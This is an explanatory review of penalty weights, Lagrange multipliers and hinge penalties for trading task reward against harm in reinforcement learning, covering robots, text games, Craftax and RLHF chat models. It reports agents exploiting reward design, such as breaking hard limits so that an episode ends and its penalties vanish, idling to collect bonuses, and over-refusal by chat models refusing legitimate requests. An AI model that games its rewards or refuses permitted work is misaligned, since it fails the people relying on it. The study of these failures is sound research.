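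They began with a planner that doesn't learn a policy. It uses a model of the building to choose the best settings every five minutes, so a bad result can't be due to a failure of reinforcement learning. One version treated the temperature range as a strict limit, while the others paid a penalty for each degree outside it. These are the scores, multiplied by 1,000:

| Treatment of discomfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
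|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

This shows the hinge penalty's exactness in practice. The threshold weight, or optimal Lagrange multiplier, is the requirement's shadow price, meaning the energy and carbon the planner could save by tolerating slightly more discomfort.

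Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price from the table's figures. Lowering the penalty from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training scenarios increased discomfort by 1.47 and reduced the weighted energy and carbon cost by 0.22, or about 0.15 per unit of added discomfort. The official score gives each unit of discomfort a weight of 0.6, roughly four times as much, so a planner following that score should keep the rooms comfortable. If the weight were below 0.15, it would be better to leave some rooms too cold. A fixed penalty would then be more suitable than a strict limit, provided that its weight matched how bad the designer thought discomfort was.

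The penalty of 10,000 worked best on the training scenarios, but it did 3.9% worse than the strict limit on unseen buildings. The loss was 11.6% in Phoenix, 4.9% in Minneapolis and zero in Denver. The shadow price varies with the building and the climate, and it evidently exceeded 10,000 in some places. A penalty of 100,000 was safe everywhere. A planner can use such a large weight because it solves each step directly, whereas a learning agent might get stuck.

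Chen and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning. The fixed-penalty agents used the official score as their reward. The Lagrangian agents started with the same weights, but training multiplied the discomfort penalty by a λ that rose while discomfort was above a threshold. The projection agents learned from the official score, with a model of the rooms correcting their actions. Each pair of figures gives the total loss and then the discomfort, both multiplied by 1,000, on scenarios held out from training:

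| Treatment | 50,000 steps | 1.2 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3, 21.9 | 48.7, 10.1 | 47.1, 21.2 |
| Multiplier | 93.2, 21.3 | 37.8, 0.6 | 28.0, 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4, 0.14 | 40.0, 0.12 | 57.2, 0.13 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start of training, when the other agents caused about 150 times as much discomfort. This is a large advantage if harm during training matters. But the projection agents' energy use and emissions got worse after about 1.3 million steps, and Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. One possible cause is that the agent learns as though its own action had produced the result, when the building received the corrected action.

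The fixed-penalty agents never learned to keep the rooms comfortable. Their weight was about four times the shadow price, large enough that the best policy under their reward would have done so, but the agents didn't find that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too diluted, because all the rooms in a building shared a single reward and each room's discomfort made up only a small part of it. The tuned multiplier gave discomfort more weight, ending at 61 in one run and 50 in the other.

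Those values suggest testing a fixed weight 50 times the official one, which the study did not do. Chen and colleagues tried only one fixed weight for the learned policies, so their results show that a multiplier can make up for a fixed weight that is adequate in theory but too weak for learning. A larger fixed weight might have done the same. The multiplier λ also never settled. It kept rising to the end because discomfort during training fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. The final ranking is tentative because each method had only two runs after the first 400,000 steps.

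None of the learned policies came close to the planner. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the planner with the strict limit scored 0.0119, compared with 0.0354 for the multiplier, 0.0499 for projection and 0.0585 for the fixed penalty. A designer with a good model of how violations arise may be better off using it directly. Many ethical harms have no such model, and Chen and colleagues note that, of these treatments, only a penalty is available without one.

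### When ending an episode cancels a penalty

Some designers punish the most serious violations by ending the episode. In the driving audit, this was often the main deterrent to crashing. But when ordinary penalties also apply, ending the episode can encourage serious violations instead.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, encountered the problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They used Constraints as Terminations. When the robot exceeds a limit, this method assigns a probability δ that the episode ends, with a higher δ for larger violations. Training multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ. For hard limits, such as falling over, δ is 1.

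The multiplication applies to penalties as well as task reward. Suppose a step earns 4 points and includes an ethical violation with a penalty of 10, for a total of −6. If the same action also exceeds a separate limit with δ = 0.25, the total becomes −4.5. If it breaks a hard limit, the total becomes 0 and the ethical penalty disappears. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that quantities designers often penalise, such as power use, tend to rise in the same movements that exceed limits on torque and speed, so the multiplier tends to reduce these penalties when they are largest.

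Whether breaking the hard limit benefits the agent overall depends on what it would have scored in the rest of the episode. If it could still earn 20 points, breaking the limit saves 6 points but forfeits those 20. If it expects to lose points from then on, ending the episode saves those too. Agents early in training are often in that position. In the first example, a clumsy agent scored −19 per episode at λ = 10, so ending the episode immediately would have improved its score. A large penalty weight can therefore teach an agent to break the hard limit, even though the designer considered this serious enough to end the episode.

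The method has a second gap of this kind when the robot exceeds several limits at once, because δ depends only on the worst violation. A robot that is already far over one limit can exceed others to a lesser degree without raising δ.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve the first problem by removing negative rewards. They replace the penalty for using power with a bonus that shrinks as power use increases. Every reward is then zero or more, so multiplying by 1 − δ can never increase the reward. Their experiments do not compare training with bonuses to training with penalties, so how much difference the change makes in practice is unknown.

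Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did test the effect of the limits. The fully constrained robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated episodes. It exceeded the knee-torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a robot trained without the soft limits (those whose δ never exceeds 0.25). But the fully constrained robot still exceeded its speed limit 11.58% of the time. The limit was 0.25 metres per second, an episode lasted 10 seconds, and some targets were 2.5 metres away, so the robot could reach the farthest ones without breaking the limit only by moving at exactly that speed for the entire episode. They regard these violations as the intended behaviour of a soft limit, which lets the robot put the task first when the two conflict.

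Replacing penalties with bonuses also brings back the risk of rewarding idleness. A robot that stands still uses little power and makes no jerky movements, so it collects the bonuses in full at every step. If they are large compared with the task reward, the robot can be drawn to idling, like the grid-world agent that stood at the water and drank.

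## Experiments in games that count moral violations

Speed limits and motor strain only loosely represent ethical harm. Games come somewhat closer because players can rob people and kill animals, and the scoring often rewards these acts.

### Penalties on candidate actions in text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues labelled every harmful act in the source code of 25 text adventures with a severity from 1 (trespassing, for example) to 3 (killing a person). In expert walkthroughs of these games, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

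Hendrycks and colleagues used an agent that estimates a Q-value for each candidate action, which is the total reward it expects from then on if it takes that action. The agent then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q. They did not change the game's reward, but subtracted 10 from the Q-value of any action that a language model classified as immoral.

The effect of such a penalty depends on its size relative to the differences between the Q-values of the available actions. Suppose stealing a lamp has a Q-value of 6 and asking for it has a Q-value of 5. Without a penalty, the agent is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to steal as to ask. With a penalty of 10, the value of stealing drops to −4 and the agent is about 8,000 times as likely to ask. Stealing would have to be worth 10 points more than asking over the rest of the game for the two to be equally likely. If the classifier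 flags every action, all the values drop by 10 and the probabilities don't change, so the agent acts as it would without the penalty. A large penalty of this kind can still push an agent into harmless but useless actions.

The researchers also tried an ordinary reward penalty of 0.5 points and tested both penalties with the hand-made labels instead of the classifier. Progress is the share of available points earned, and immorality is the total severity of the harmful acts in an episode.

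| Penalty | Source of the flags | Progress | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| 10 off the Q-value | classifier | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| 10 off the Q-value | labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 off the reward | classifier | 3.68% | 2.15 |
| 0.5 off the reward | labels | 3.64% | 1.26 |

(The paper's text says the classifier version cut immorality by 64%, but these averages give 39%.)

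Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that penalising the Q-value works better than penalising the reward. However, the two penalties differ in size by a factor of 20, and a larger reward penalty might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also note that a reward penalty has the advantage of being able to reflect what an action turns out to cause. The Q-value penalty is based on an assessment made before the action, so it works from the start of training, before the agent has learned anything from its own bad behaviour.

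Neither penalty reduced progress much, but agents that finish under 4% of a game may rarely reach the places where progress requires harm. The expert walkthroughs, which finish every game, have an average immorality of 14.12.

In 2023 Pan and colleagues applied the same method to MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games. A player choosing at random earned 12% of the available points. Without a penalty, the agents earned 29.7% and committed 62% more violations than the random player. With the penalty, they earned 27.7% and committed 6% more. The penalty therefore removed most of the extra violations that came from playing for points, but it didn't make the agents more ethical than the random player.

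Mujtaba and colleagues also steered finished agents without retraining them, by mixing the agent's action probabilities with those of an ethics classifier. An even mixture reduced violations to about the random player's level, but points fell to 15.6%. When the classifier alone chose the actions, the agents scored 11.9%, no better than random play. They kept moving through the story but no longer pursued the task, which is probably the form paralysis takes in a game where the player must always act. Total violations were still 95% of the random level, partly because each steered agent targeted only one kind, though killing fell to half when it was the target.

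### Three dilemmas in Craftax

Singh and colleagues put the penalty into the reward, tried several sizes, and compared them with multipliers. They used Craftax, the survival game from the first section. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a world of nine floors where the player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, and fights. Each achievement earns points once per episode, from 1 for collecting wood to 8 for the hardest achievements. The player also loses 0.1 points for each point of damage and regains them on recovery.

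On top of these rules, Singh and colleagues defined three dilemmas:

- No Killing forbids killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food. The agent can grow and eat plants instead.
- Sustainability allows eight units of wood per episode and counts every further unit as a violation.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

Each agent trained on one dilemma, with a basic penalty of 10 points per violation. In one group of runs, the researchers kept the penalty at 10 and varied whether the first violation, the fourth, or none ended the episode. In another group, they multiplied the penalty by a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, so the penalty ranged from 1 to 100 points per violation. A third group used a Lagrange multiplier with a budget of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode on average.

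The remaining group trained on a score for each episode as a whole. For an episode with task reward R and v violations, this score is

g(v) × R − c × v

The factor g(v) is close to 1 while the agent is within its allowance and close to 0 once it exceeds it, and c is a small penalty per violation. With an allowance of one kill and c = 1, an agent with 34 points and one kill scores about 33, and a second kill brings the score down to about −2. The first kill therefore lowers the score by about 1 point and the second by about 35, which no single λ can reproduce.

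Training pays the agent the change in this score at every step, so that the payments add up to the episode's final score. The agent also sees its running totals, because the best action depends on whether it has used up the allowance. (An agent that has exceeded its allowance has almost nothing left to gain from the task. This hardly matters if it happens rarely, but it would be an odd incentive for a machine in the middle of a real job.)

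The study consisted of 183 training runs, with three seeds per setting. Each run lasted a billion steps and took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor, for a total of roughly 550 processor-hours across all runs. Singh and colleagues then scored every agent in the same version of the game, which counted violations without penalising them or ending the episode. They counted actual deaths because the game's achievement records include only the first kill of each type in an episode. Each setting produced about 2,400 complete episodes.

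### What a kill was worth

These are the main results for No Killing. The last column is an estimate from the published distributions and per-step rates.

| Agent | Return | Episodes with a kill | Kills per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.1 | 95% | 2.2 |
| Weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 0.9 |
| Multiplier, budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 0.5 |
| Allowance of one kill | 34.2 | 48% or 56% | 0.5 |
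| Fixed penalty of 10 | 31.8 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Allowance of zero | 30.9 | 0% | 0 |

(The paper's own tables disagree about how often the agent with an allowance of one killed, giving 0.48 in one place and 0.56 in another.)

The break-even rule explains why the weight of 0.1 had so little effect. At that weight, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per kill, while Singh and colleagues put the marginal gain from a kill at about 2.5 points. The agent therefore still gains about 1.5 points per kill. It would break even at a weight of about 0.25, and the other four weights are all higher than that.

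The value of a kill also depends on how many the agent already commits. Going from no penalty to a weight of 0.1, agents gave up about 1.4 points for each kill avoided. They gave up about 2.4 points per kill going from the weight of 0.1 to the multiplier, and about 5 going from the multiplier to the fixed penalty of 10. These figures are rough, since the returns are uncertain by around a point, but they show the diminishing returns that a workable range requires, with the first kill in an episode worth the most and later ones worth less.

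The agent trained with the multiplier used its whole budget, averaging about half a kill per episode. Singh and colleagues report that λ rose only when the budget was lower than the unpenalised agent's rate of violations. A budget of 4 would therefore have had no effect on an agent that kills about twice per episode.

All three versions of the 10-point penalty ended with returns between 31.5 and 31.9, so it made little difference whether a kill ended the episode. The penalty alone was already four times the typical gain. Ending the episode was an extra deterrent here, because an agent that expects to earn 30 points loses by stopping early. For the lunar robot, ending the episode could instead be a way to escape penalties.

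### Why no agent stopped playing

Returns at strict compliance were about 31, or 84% of the unpenalised agent's return. Even with a penalty of 100 points per kill, the agent kept playing and completed most of the task.

The scoring rules account for much of this. Eating a cow is worth 1 point, and eating a snail or a bat is worth 3, each only once per episode. Together they make up 7 of the 226 points available from the game's achievements. Trained agents score far below 226, so 7 points matter to their totals, and they lost about that many, 5 or 6, by complying. Some of the loss may also come from having less food. But most of their points came from achievements that didn't involve harmless creatures.

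A well-behaved policy can also avoid violations almost completely, because killing requires an attack, the agent can choose not to attack, and the detector doesn't count other actions as kills. A policy that earns 31 points with no kills has the same score at any λ, so the workable range of λ has no upper limit.

The agent was also unlikely to get stuck during training. Early on, it can earn points by collecting wood, drinking water or placing a table, none of which risks a penalty. Standing still earns no points and, in a survival game, presumably ends in starvation.

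It is less clear how much the plants helped. Singh and colleagues call farming a viable alternative, but Matthews and colleagues found that agents in a simpler version of the game very rarely managed to eat a plant. Those agents were free to kill cows, so they had less reason to learn to eat plants.

Agents in Craftax can learn avoidance under other conditions. In early experiments, Matthews and colleagues gave 1 point for every achievement. Agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and could earn nothing more, so they learned to stay out. The designers then raised the rewards for harder achievements to 3, 5 and 8 points, a remedy that increases task reward relative to the loss from failure. The danger there came with a whole region of the game. An ethical penalty for a harm that could happen anywhere underground would be more likely to keep agents out than a penalty for a specific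 act they can decline.

### Equal averages and unequal worst episodes

On a plot of average return against average violations, all the methods lie on roughly the same frontier. Singh and colleagues expected this because each point on that frontier can be reached with some linear weighting. They argue that if the per-episode score had beaten the weights and multipliers on this plot, the likely explanation would have been that those were poorly tuned.

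To see how the violations were spread out, they sorted each agent's episodes by number of violations and averaged the worst tenth. (This is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at 10%.) They compared agents with similar returns:

| Agent | Return | Episodes with two or more kills | Average in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of one kill | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier, budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
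| Weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

In a sample of 1,000 episodes, the worst tenth would be 100 episodes. With the multiplier, 13 of those would contain at least two kills and the other 87 would contain one, an average of about 1.13 kills per episode. With the weight of 0.1, all 100 would contain at least two kills and 17 would contain three or more, an average of about 2.2.

The difference between the per-episode score and the multiplier is statistically clear but amounts to only 9 episodes in 1,000. No Killing is an easy case for a multiplier because a second kill adds so little reward that an agent averaging half a kill per episode will naturally kill once in every other episode. Raising the allowance from one kill to two and then four did not increase the return (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), although the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10.

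The agent with a weight of 0.1 had far worse episodes, but it also killed almost twice as often on average as the other two. The comparison matches agents by return, but this agent's return was a point higher. Much of its bad tail therefore comes from too small a penalty. An agent with a heavier weight and a return of 32.9 had a figure of only 1.18 for its worst tenth of episodes.

Seeing the running totals might have given the per-episode agent an unfair advantage, so Singh and colleagues also showed them to agents trained with ordinary weights. One of these agents averaged 1.12 in its worst tenth, close to the 1.18 of the agent trained with the heavier weight and without the totals. Singh and colleagues conclude that the per-episode agent did better because of its objective. The comparison is a little indirect, because the agent that averaged 1.12 had a return of 32.5, lower than the per-episode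 agent's 34.2.

Sustainability looks like a harder test of averages, since an agent already over the limit can gain from every further unit of wood. Without a penalty, agents took about five units too many per episode. At a return of about 34.5, the agent with an allowance of one violation averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and exceeded one violation in 10% of all episodes. At the same return, the multiplier agent averaged 3.73 violations in its worst tenth and exceeded one violation in 55% of all episodes.

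The 1.14 is hard to reconcile with the 10%, because if a tenth of an agent's episodes contain two or more violations, its worst tenth must average at least two. The published figures are presumably averages over three seeds that behaved very differently, which would fit the paper's remark that one Sustainability seed collapsed. The contrast with the multiplier is large enough that it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

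### When an average is enough

Singh and colleagues want ethical harms scored per episode because later good conduct does not undo them. They accept averages for limits on power use, bandwidth or long-run cost, where a good episode can make up for a bad one, and they consider a multiplier the simplest good choice there.

That argument also has to show why the distribution of violations across episodes matters. If every death counts equally, two kills in one episode are as bad as one kill in each of two episodes, so the designer should care about the total, which the average captures. Distribution matters when violations make each other worse. For example, cutting sixteen trees in one forest may destroy it, while two forests may each survive losing eight. Distribution also matters when the rule applies to each episode, as with a maximum dose for each patient. The case for a per-episode limit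 is therefore stronger for collecting wood than for killing cows.

Averages are also enough when an episode can contain at most one violation, for instance because a crash ends the trip. An average of 0.02 crashes per trip then means that 2% of trips end in a crash, and examining the worst trips separately would add no information.

Where the distribution does matter, averaging violations over the worst tenth of episodes can still hide the rarest disasters. The two policies in the first section, one with a violation in every tenth episode and one with ten violations in every hundredth, both average 1 by this measure, because the worst tenth contains all their violations. Averaging over the worst 1% instead gives 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. A designer worried about rare catastrophes should choose a tail no larger than the share of episodes that contain one, and will need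 enough test episodes to fill it.

### A dilemma that never tempted the agent

Proportional Force tested almost nothing, because the unpenalised agent had no harmful habit for a penalty to correct. It killed distant enemies at a rate of 0.000014 per step, or roughly once in 200 episodes. The rule was also crude, because it counted killing an archer who was shooting from six tiles away as unprovoked.

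A penalty learned from data can misrank episodes that have more violations than any in the data. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate their per-episode rule, using pairs of episodes with the better one marked. For Proportional Force, no episode in the data contained more than one violation. When task reward was 40 points, the network scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one violation at −26.2, so the worse episode ranked higher. Agents trained on the network's scores earned about 1.5 points less than agents trained on the rule itself and were no safer. On No Killing, where the data included episodes with up to 11 kills, the network worked about as well as the rule.

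Discounting is another source of error. The per-step rewards add up exactly to the episode's score only without discounting, and the main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. Compared with training without a discount, this lowered return on No Killing by about 3 points, a gap as large as many of the differences between methods. It left compliance there unchanged and improved results on Sustainability.

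Overall, two dilemmas in one game provide the evidence, with three seeds each and one of those seeds collapsed.

### Fixed weights and multipliers on trolley problems

A second benchmark, *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026; this is a different Singh), gives a less even result. It contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal. Meanwhile, a runaway trolley heads towards people, animals or robots, and the agent can pull levers to divert it or, in some versions, push a bystander in front of it.

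The benchmark scores morality from 0 to 1 using a ranked list of rules, such as harming as few humans as possible, then as few animals, then as few robots. An agent trained with a fixed penalty weight had the highest score in all 14 combinations of scenario and rule list that Rosen and colleagues report. On the classic lever problem it scored 0.935, compared with 0.024 with a Lagrange multiplier and 0.037 with no penalty. Constrained Policy Optimization, which also enforces a budget, came second with 0.890, although multipliers had beaten it on Safety Gym.

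The multiplier probably failed because of how it was set up. In four of the 14 cases, its score matched the unpenalised agent's to three decimal places, as one would expect if λ stayed too low to affect behaviour. A loose budget or a small step size could have kept λ that low. Constrained Policy Optimization also uses a budget and did much better, so budgets themselves don't seem to be the problem.

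The scores also leave out task reward, so they don't measure how much of it the fixed-weight agent gave up to act morally. An agent acting at random beat the multiplier in 13 of the 14 cases and scored 0.955 in one scenario. An agent can evidently score high without being able to do the task, and an idle agent could score very well in some scenarios.

The benchmark's way of turning ranked rules into penalties also complicates the choice of penalty size. It gives each rule a weight far greater than all the rules below it combined, so that lower rules can't outweigh a higher one. At the suggested setting, two rules have weights of 200 and 1, and three rules have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. If the designer scales the three weights to add up to 1 and sets λ = 100, the agent loses 99 points for breaking the top rule, about 1 for the middle rule and 0.005 for the lowest. It also loses at least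 0.1 points for each step it takes, so it would break the lowest rule to save a single step. Rosen and colleagues found that the fixed-weight agents followed the highest-ranked rules very well, often at the expense of the lower ones.

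## Weighing harmlessness against helpfulness in chat models

A chat model trades task reward against harm much as a game-playing agent does, but a program can't count the harm in an answer the way it counts kills or collisions. Developers therefore train a reward model to score each answer's helpfulness, which is the task reward, and a cost model to score its harm. Both learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to get better scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An episode is one prompt and one answer. The penalised score for an answer with helpfulness score r and harm score c is r − λc.

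Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for interpreting these scores, people prefer one answer to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the scores differ by 1 point, 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 4 points, 98% would.

For a chat model, refusing is the equivalent of idling. It can refuse any prompt, which takes no skill and rarely harms anyone. The model complies with harmful requests if λ is too small, but a λ that is too large makes it refuse harmless ones as well, which is called over-refusal.

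Suppose that answering either of two requests scores 4 points higher for helpfulness than refusing. One request asks for help with a crime, and answering it raises the harm score by 8. The other asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and answering it raises the harm score by 1 because of the word "kill". By the break-even rule, refusing to help with the crime scores higher once λ exceeds 4/8 = 0.5, and refusing the harmless question scores higher once λ exceeds 4/1 = 4. A λ between 0.5 and 4 therefore favors refusing the first request and answering the second.

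The change is gradual in practice, because RLHF also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The strength of this second penalty is written β. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the best policy at a given λ then has a closed form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^((r − λc)/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference model refuses both requests half the time and β = 1, the best policy refuses this often:

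| λ | Refuses the crime | Refuses the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 98% | 5% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 12% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The refusal rate rises smoothly with λ, so over-refusal starts well before λ = 4. The smooth rise also lets a Lagrange multiplier settle at a value that meets the budget exactly, instead of alternating between a policy that exceeds the budget and one that refuses too much. With β = 0.1 the rise is much steeper, and refusals of the harmless question go from 12% at λ = 3.8 to 88% at λ = 4.2.

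### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers report both how often a model complies with harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), because a model could score perfectly on either measure alone by refusing everything or refusing nothing. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

The over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each answer with a list of stock refusal phrases. By this measure, the language model Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 harmless prompts and a safety-trained model refused 1.86%. Matching phrases is easy, but it misses answers that leave out the requested information without including an apology. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human graders counted such answers as refusals, along with answers that focus on risks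 instead of addressing the request.

Chat models can differ widely in how often they refuse the same requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a panel of leading models the same biology research prompts. The models refused outright in 30.2% of all trials, or 47.3% counting partial answers and non-responses. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests, so excessive refusal is a real problem in this field.

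Some studies combine the two rates into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and the share of its refusals that are justified. A harmonic mean stays low if either share is low. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything scores 0.67, and so does a model that refuses half of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Readers therefore also need the separate rates to tell an unhelpful model from an unsafe one.

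A model can have a low rate of harm without over-refusing. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions and found almost no correlation between violations and over-refusal (−0.10). Within a family of models with few violations, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. One would expect this if each family has its own frontier between harm and help, and caution moves a model along it.

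### Seven fixed weights against a multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say in *Safe RLHF* that they were the first to train a chat model with a limit on harm. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm. Clear instructions for a crime would rank as both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

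Dai and colleagues' cost model gives positive scores to answers it classifies as harmful and negative scores to those it classifies as safe. A score of 0 means an even chance that the answer is harmful, and a score of −3 means about a 5% chance. They limited the average score to at most 0 in the first round of training and −3 in two later rounds. They would have preferred to hold every answer to the limit, but found this hard to guarantee. Limiting the average is a weaker requirement because safe answers can offset harmful ones, as when nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average 0.

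The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost − budget)

Each update therefore changes λ by a percentage of its current value, and λ never reaches zero. With the later rounds' step size of α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over budget, λ would rise by 8% if it started at 1 but by only 0.8% if it started at 0.1. Once λ has fallen very low, it responds slowly when harm returns.

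For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but produced smaller improvements than the multiplier.

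The unbounded cost scale helps explain why a weight of 5 was already too high. An answer with a cost of −3 is almost certainly safe, yet at that weight, lowering the cost to −6 adds 15 points to the reward. A fixed weight keeps rewarding the model for making safe answers even safer, and a bland refusal is an easy way to do that. The multiplier falls once the average cost is within budget, which weakens this incentive.

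The comparison leaves open whether a fixed weight between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5 could match the multiplier. If none can, the multiplier's advantage must come from how λ changed during training. The helpfulness score is also a poor measure of over-refusal because it rewards detailed answers to harmful requests. Some of the drop in helpfulness at high weights may therefore have come from refusals that the designers wanted.

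After three rounds of training, the model gave harmful answers to 2.45% of the evaluation prompts, according to crowdworkers, and human judges rated it safer and more helpful than Alpaca-7B. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because in the later rounds researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers, added them to the training data and trained new reward and cost models.

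### A dispute over the multiplier

Several successors keep the separate scores but change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chat model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes an answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that training a reward model, a cost model and a chat model takes too much memory and computation.

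Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispute the multiplier itself. They replace it with a hinge penalty on average cost above the budget, and the cost model with a classifier trained on about 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. To separate the two changes, they trained four chat models and had people judge the answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
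|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | hinge penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | hinge penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The hinge penalty added 6 percentage points of safety with the old cost model and 18 with the new classifier. This is direct evidence against the multiplier, but the size of the gap may depend on settings. The classifier's scores run only from 0 to 1, whereas the old model's scores could exceed the budget by several points. Pandit and colleagues say they left the main training setup unchanged. If that includes the multiplier's step size, λ would have risen much more slowly with the new classifier. The prompts also came from their own dataset, which includes many jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), and they had built the classifier to handle jailbreaks.

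The gap was smaller on XSTest, which neither model had trained on. Human judges found that the multiplier-trained Safe RLHF model wrongly refused 29 of the 250 harmless prompts (11.6%) and complied with 21 of the 200 harmful ones (10.5%). The model trained with the new method wrongly refused 25 (10.0%) and complied with 9 (4.5%). The new method reduced harmful compliance by more than half without increasing over-refusal, though the two models differ in both cost model and objective.

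A fixed hinge weight also needs tuning. Many answers to jailbreaks stayed unsafe when λ varied between 3 and 10 during training. Fixing λ at 30 made every answer score as safe but sharply reduced helpfulness. In theory, a weight above the threshold should not reduce helpfulness. The drop may have occurred because noisy estimates of the average cost triggered the abrupt swings that a large hinge weight can cause. Pandit and colleagues concede that the right λ depends on the task.

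The certificate in their title is also loose at moderate weights. Their theorem limits the excess average cost to ε if the weight λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible helpfulness score. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, a weight of 30 guarantees only that the excess is at most about 0.33, which is large on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take a weight of 1,000.

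### Making refusals cost something

Another way to prevent over-refusal is to penalize unnecessary refusals. *InvThink* (2025) tests a safety reward that deducts a fixed 0.3 points when the model refuses a prompt that a judge model classifies as safe.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts and reward each group differently. On harmful prompts, safer final answers earn more reward. On harmless prompts, the final answer is rewarded only for helpfulness. A model that refuses everything therefore scores well on harmful prompts but badly on harmless ones. Because the two groups have separate rewards, the method doesn't need a λ to weigh helpfulness against harm within one answer.

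Their model also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kim and Kumar reward harmful reasoning on harmful prompts, up to a limit, so that the model considers what a request could lead to before it settles on a safe answer. When they combined the rewards for reasoning and answer into one total, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the two separately fixed the problem. They report that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusal among the open models of its size and class that they tested.

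### Switching between scores at a threshold

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a reward that uses either a safety score or a helpfulness score, without weighting one against the other. Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

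This resembles ranking policies with a tolerance for violations. For an untagged prompt, a safety score of 0.2 is as good as 0.9, so the model gains nothing by becoming more cautious than the threshold requires. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% would count as safe enough for the helpfulness score to decide their reward.

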